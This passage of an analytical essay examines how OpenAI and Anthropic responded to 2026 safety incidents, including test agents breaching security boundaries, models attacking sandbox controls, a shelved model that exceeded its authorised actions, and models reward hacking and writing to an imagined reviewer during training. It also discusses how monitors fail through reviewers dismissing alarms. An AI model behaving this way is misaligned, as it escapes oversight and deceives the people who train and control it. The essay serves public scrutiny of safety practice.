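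The incident also revealed that OpenAI had not monitored every test that gave a model tools. Staff had concentrated on the company's internal use of its best models and on its largest training runs, which they considered the most dangerous activities. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the incident, so the agents in this research were under weaker controls than customers' agents. The company acknowledged that it needed to go beyond its current framework.

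Under one of OpenAI's new rules, if the monitoring system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. Otherwise OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas in the Columbia case the engineers had to show a need for photographs of the wing before they could have them.

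### One model released, another shelved

Astra got a perfect score on a standard test of hacking ability. OpenAI's staff suspected that the model had seen some of the problems during training, so they built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra also did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then found that Astra could discover unknown flaws in well-protected software and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI gave Astra the most serious grade in its framework based on this evidence.

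The company could have used its discretion to choose a grade lower than Critical, so its decision is some evidence of honest assessment. But its incentives were mixed, because the Critical grade required stronger safeguards and also advertised Astra to businesses that want to find flaws in their own systems.

OpenAI could still release Astra at this grade once it judged that the model's safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. Most of the evidence for that judgement came from its own tests. In one set, people tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 59 per cent. In addition to refusals, OpenAI uses software that looks for misuse and applies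 stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

Another test gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but Astra's true rate may not be zero. A model that makes no attempts in 100 tests, for example, could still have a true rate as high as about 3 per cent. It could also behave differently in settings unlike the test.

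OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It planned to offer the advanced hacking functions first to a small group of testers and then, through a programme called Daybreak Blue, to more people who defend computer systems. It warned other customers that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI lost some sales and goodwill because of these restrictions but could still sell the rest of the product, so it gave up much less by being cautious than it would have if it could only release everything or nothing.

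AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after publishing its assessment. The company had promised to publish fuller test results only at launch, which left outsiders almost no time to challenge the decision beforehand.

On 28 September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to the actions it was authorised to take.

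This is stronger evidence of restraint than the limits on Astra, because OpenAI gave up a planned release date after its own tests found a fault. But few businesses would trust their files to an agent that exceeds its instructions, so commercial judgement could have led to the same decision. OpenAI could also still sell Astra, so it lost only what an improved version would have added.

The company was also under unusual scrutiny at the time. In late September, after further incidents, it paused other training and tool-based work on its most capable models. The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India gave different accounts of which incident prompted the pause. Shelving a model that might act outside its authority was easier to justify that week than it would have been at a quieter time.

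OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for what a model can do but not for how reliably it obeys, so someone had to judge how much disobedience was acceptable. A month later, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which it also rated Critical in cybersecurity, so the company had not decided to hold back every new model with such abilities.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's announcement two days earlier. US Representative Casar's office noted in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. The office argued that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have found the incidents. Anthropic's own account supports this criticism, though members of Congress who question a company have reason to be severe. The company had monitored some risky evaluations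 live, but had generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards.

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. Evaluations are themselves a safety measure, so a developer that stops testing but keeps to its release date knows less about the model it is selling. In its post, Anthropic does not mention delaying a release. It describes new protections, including a program that blocks a suspicious action and alerts a person, and says that evaluations resumed once these were in place.

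Pausing the riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks was closer to a commercial cost. These environments are the tasks, tools and scoring systems a model learns from. Most were running again by 31 August, while some had to wait for a manual review or better monitoring.

Anthropic had taken measures earlier, without a public accident forcing it to. In February, staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding too many disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Staff discarded three days of training, changed the training environments and restarted from an earlier copy of the model.

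By spring Anthropic was producing new training environments faster than it could check them. Automated tools flagged suspect ones, but a person had to decide how to handle each, and faults accumulated. Staff also found that some runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's written reasoning, which could teach the model to hide its thinking. In April Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the system and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. More than 10 per cent of the environments had problems, and staff put those back only after fixing them.

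At about the same time, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused development of most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. These decisions came before the July disclosures, so public embarrassment does not explain them. Business reasons may partly explain them, since thieves might steal a valuable model and a model that learns to cheat is less useful to customers.

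The checks still failed in places. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. The reviewers overruled these findings, though perhaps in good faith. Suppose a monitor examines 100,000 training runs, of which 10 are dangerous, and it catches nine of those but wrongly flags one in 200 of the others. Reviewers would receive about 509 warnings, of which only nine would be real. Someone who has just dismissed 50 false alarms can easily dismiss a real one, particularly if colleagues are waiting to use the environment. Anthropic is making warnings harder to dismiss, which will help only if it also gives reviewers enough time or reduces the number of false alarms.

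Anthropic also tested whether training in faulty environments affects a model's behaviour. It trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated, or could have. In simulations, that model became willing to attack other systems to get a high score. Before this training, the same model did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several models Anthropic had already released.

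Researchers could compare the model before and after the extra training, which gives good reason to think that removing bad environments prevents some dangerous behaviour. The comparison does not show how much the April freeze achieved, because ordinary training mixes a few faulty environments with many sound ones. Anthropic suspects that its work prevented worse incidents and that the remaining faults contributed to the ones it had, which is plausible, though neither claim is easy to prove.

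In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has added tests for the behaviour the audits missed, including a badly configured task with no permitted solution. The earlier audits, like the battery scans on the 787, could give a clean result because they could not detect the fault that mattered.

Anthropic published a Risk Report on 14 August, as its new policy required. It disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon had not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A safeguard can therefore be missing for eleven months without anyone granting a waiver. Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very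 low" to "low" in the report, and said it had no plans to release one of its internal models. Safety, cost or a lack of demand could explain that decision.

### David Robinson's criticism and OpenAI's reply

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in an essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

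He objected mainly to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and improving safeguards as problems appear. He thought the practice came from a culture that began with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", as quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. He wrote that the company was rushing from one launch to the next without taking enough care. People Matters quotes his view that people must "look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and discuss culture.

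Learning from mistakes works well when they are small and repairable, but it is a bad strategy if one of them could not be undone. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model carries a 1 per cent chance of an irreversible disaster. Over 20 models, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18 per cent, however much the company learns from its smaller failures. People who think the true risk per model is close to zero will see much less wrong with OpenAI's method.

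The Hugging Face incident can support arguments both for and against iterative deployment. Nobody lost control permanently, and OpenAI improved its security afterwards, much as the approach is supposed to work. But the incident happened during testing, so releasing products gradually gave no protection against it.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The company also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its live monitoring so that it could stop bad behaviour earlier in training.

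The August pause is weak support for this reply because it followed an accident, and Robinson's complaint was about waiting for problems to appear. The restrictions on Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra are better support, since OpenAI acted on tests before release. These decisions show that the company can stop or limit a release, but they do not refute Robinson's claim that its ordinary pace leaves too little time to find the problems that would justify stopping.

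Robinson is an unusually useful witness because he helped write the procedure, which gave him little reason to belittle it, and he saw many launches up close. But he is only one person, and someone who has resigned in protest is likely to remember the worst moments. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he thought the company's speed made it almost impossible to change its thinking from inside.

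The culture Robinson describes is also hard to separate from commercial pressure. Anthropic presents itself as the more cautious company, yet it had similar incidents in the same months and had also failed to monitor the tests in which they occurred. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, the departing head of Anthropic's safeguards research, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. If two companies with different reputations fail in similar ways, competition for customers and better models may explain more than either company's culture. But both companies recruit from the same industry, and Robinson blamed Silicon Valley as a whole, so a shared culture could also explain the similarity.

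### Do employees speak up?

Formal risk assessment depends on people reporting what they know, and complaints about silence in AI companies predate the 2026 incidents. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report commissioned by the US government that found significant concern among workers at leading developers. Later that year, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories gave few details. Their claims are therefore hard to check, though such agreements would have left them little room to say more.

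Some staff may not know enough about their company's safety commitments to object when a launch would break one. Obsolete's 2025 article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a former OpenAI employee who said that information about safety procedures was so divided up that "I could never really tell what we had promised". Obsolete also repeated a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. OpenAI replied that its practices were still very rigorous and suggested that the description was unfair.

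In October 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a survey in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky. The figure comes from Movchan Agency, which published the survey on its own blog. Without a sample size or an account of how the agency found its respondents, 82 per cent is not a reliable estimate for the industry, still less for OpenAI or Anthropic.

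A survey's result can depend heavily on who chooses to respond. If workers who had kept quiet were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, a true figure of 60 per cent would appear as 82. The question also covered concerns about a product's abilities and accuracy, so someone who had once let an exaggerated sales claim pass would count the same as someone who had hidden a serious danger.

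The reasons respondents gave are plausible even if the percentages are unreliable. Asked why they had stayed silent, 42 per cent said they feared that the industry would blacklist them, and 40 per cent said they feared losing shares in their company. Employees at a fast-growing developer often receive part of their pay in shares that become theirs over several years. If an engineer expects shares worth $2 million, and raising a concern carries a 5 per cent chance that she will lose her job before receiving them, her expected loss from speaking up is $100,000. She may also gain if the company releases its next model on time.

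Anthropic said in August that many of its employees and some of its senior leaders had signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI development. The company shared that position, so signing was much safer than telling a manager that a model is not ready. Mint reported that OpenAI recently dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Such rules can protect real secrets, and the report does not show that the three were dismissed for criticising the company's safety practices. Even so, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious about what they say.

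Boeing surveyed its delegated engineers, a known group within one company, about pressure in a specific job. OpenAI and Anthropic could run similar surveys and let an outsider publish the results. Figures on how many staff objected before each launch, and how often an objection changed the decision, would be even more useful.

### Can AI developers copy nuclear power and aviation?

Robinson wants AI companies to run "like nuclear power plants or busy airports", with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one human mistake cannot cause a disaster. He also wants new science to come before more capable models, to ensure that those models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

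The usual objection to applying nuclear and aviation practices to AI is that they suit machines that engineers understand. A designer can estimate how often a pump will fail because thousands of similar pumps have run for years. The pump's functions stay the same between inspections, and its successor will probably work in much the same way. AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and they may replace it within months with one that behaves differently. Anthropic calls the study of dangerous behaviour in models "unsettled science".

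There is good reason to distrust precise risk figures for AI. Nobody can currently show that a model meets the airliner standard of less than one catastrophe in a billion hours, and a company that adopted that standard would probably rely on guesses. Long qualification programmes are also less useful if the tests cannot reveal the behaviour that matters.

Many other practices do not need such detailed knowledge. An inspector with no stake in the launch can refuse to sign even if nobody fully understands the machine. Engineers can record every fault, and managers can decide before a test which results would make them stop. Anthropic found that it had relied largely on one barrier, the correct configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. OpenAI now designs its networks so that a single failure should not give a model access to the internet. Using several barriers and planning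 for single failures would both be familiar to a nuclear engineer, and both can work even if nobody can explain why a model tries to get out.

Extra barriers add much less protection if one flaw can defeat them all, as when a second weld inspector relies on the first inspector's form. Unlike a leaking pipe, a capable AI model may also search for a way through the barriers.

OpenAI also expects AI models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. This could help defences keep pace with threats, but models trained in similar ways may miss the same attacks. The closest lesson from aviation is to avoid backups that depend on the same component. A developer could use monitors built in different ways and keep some simple physical or network barriers that no model controls.

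Older industries did not fully understand their machines at first either. As Tom's Hardware notes, they learned much of what they know from disasters that killed thousands of people. This history weakens the objection that these practices work only for mature technology, but it also creates a problem for Robinson, who wants AI companies to meet similar standards without the decades of trial and error that produced them. Companies can adopt some of these standards directly, such as making inspectors independent of the people responsible for the schedule. Other standards depend on knowing which small faults tend to precede a catastrophe, and AI companies have only begun to collect the records needed to learn this.

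An AI developer that delays its work for safety might worry that a careless rival will overtake it, whereas a power company that shuts a reactor for repairs need not. The slowest safety practices are therefore easier to justify if every developer has to follow them. A company can keep complete test records, give an inspector a veto or add another barrier around a test without falling months behind, so it can adopt these practices even if its rivals do not.
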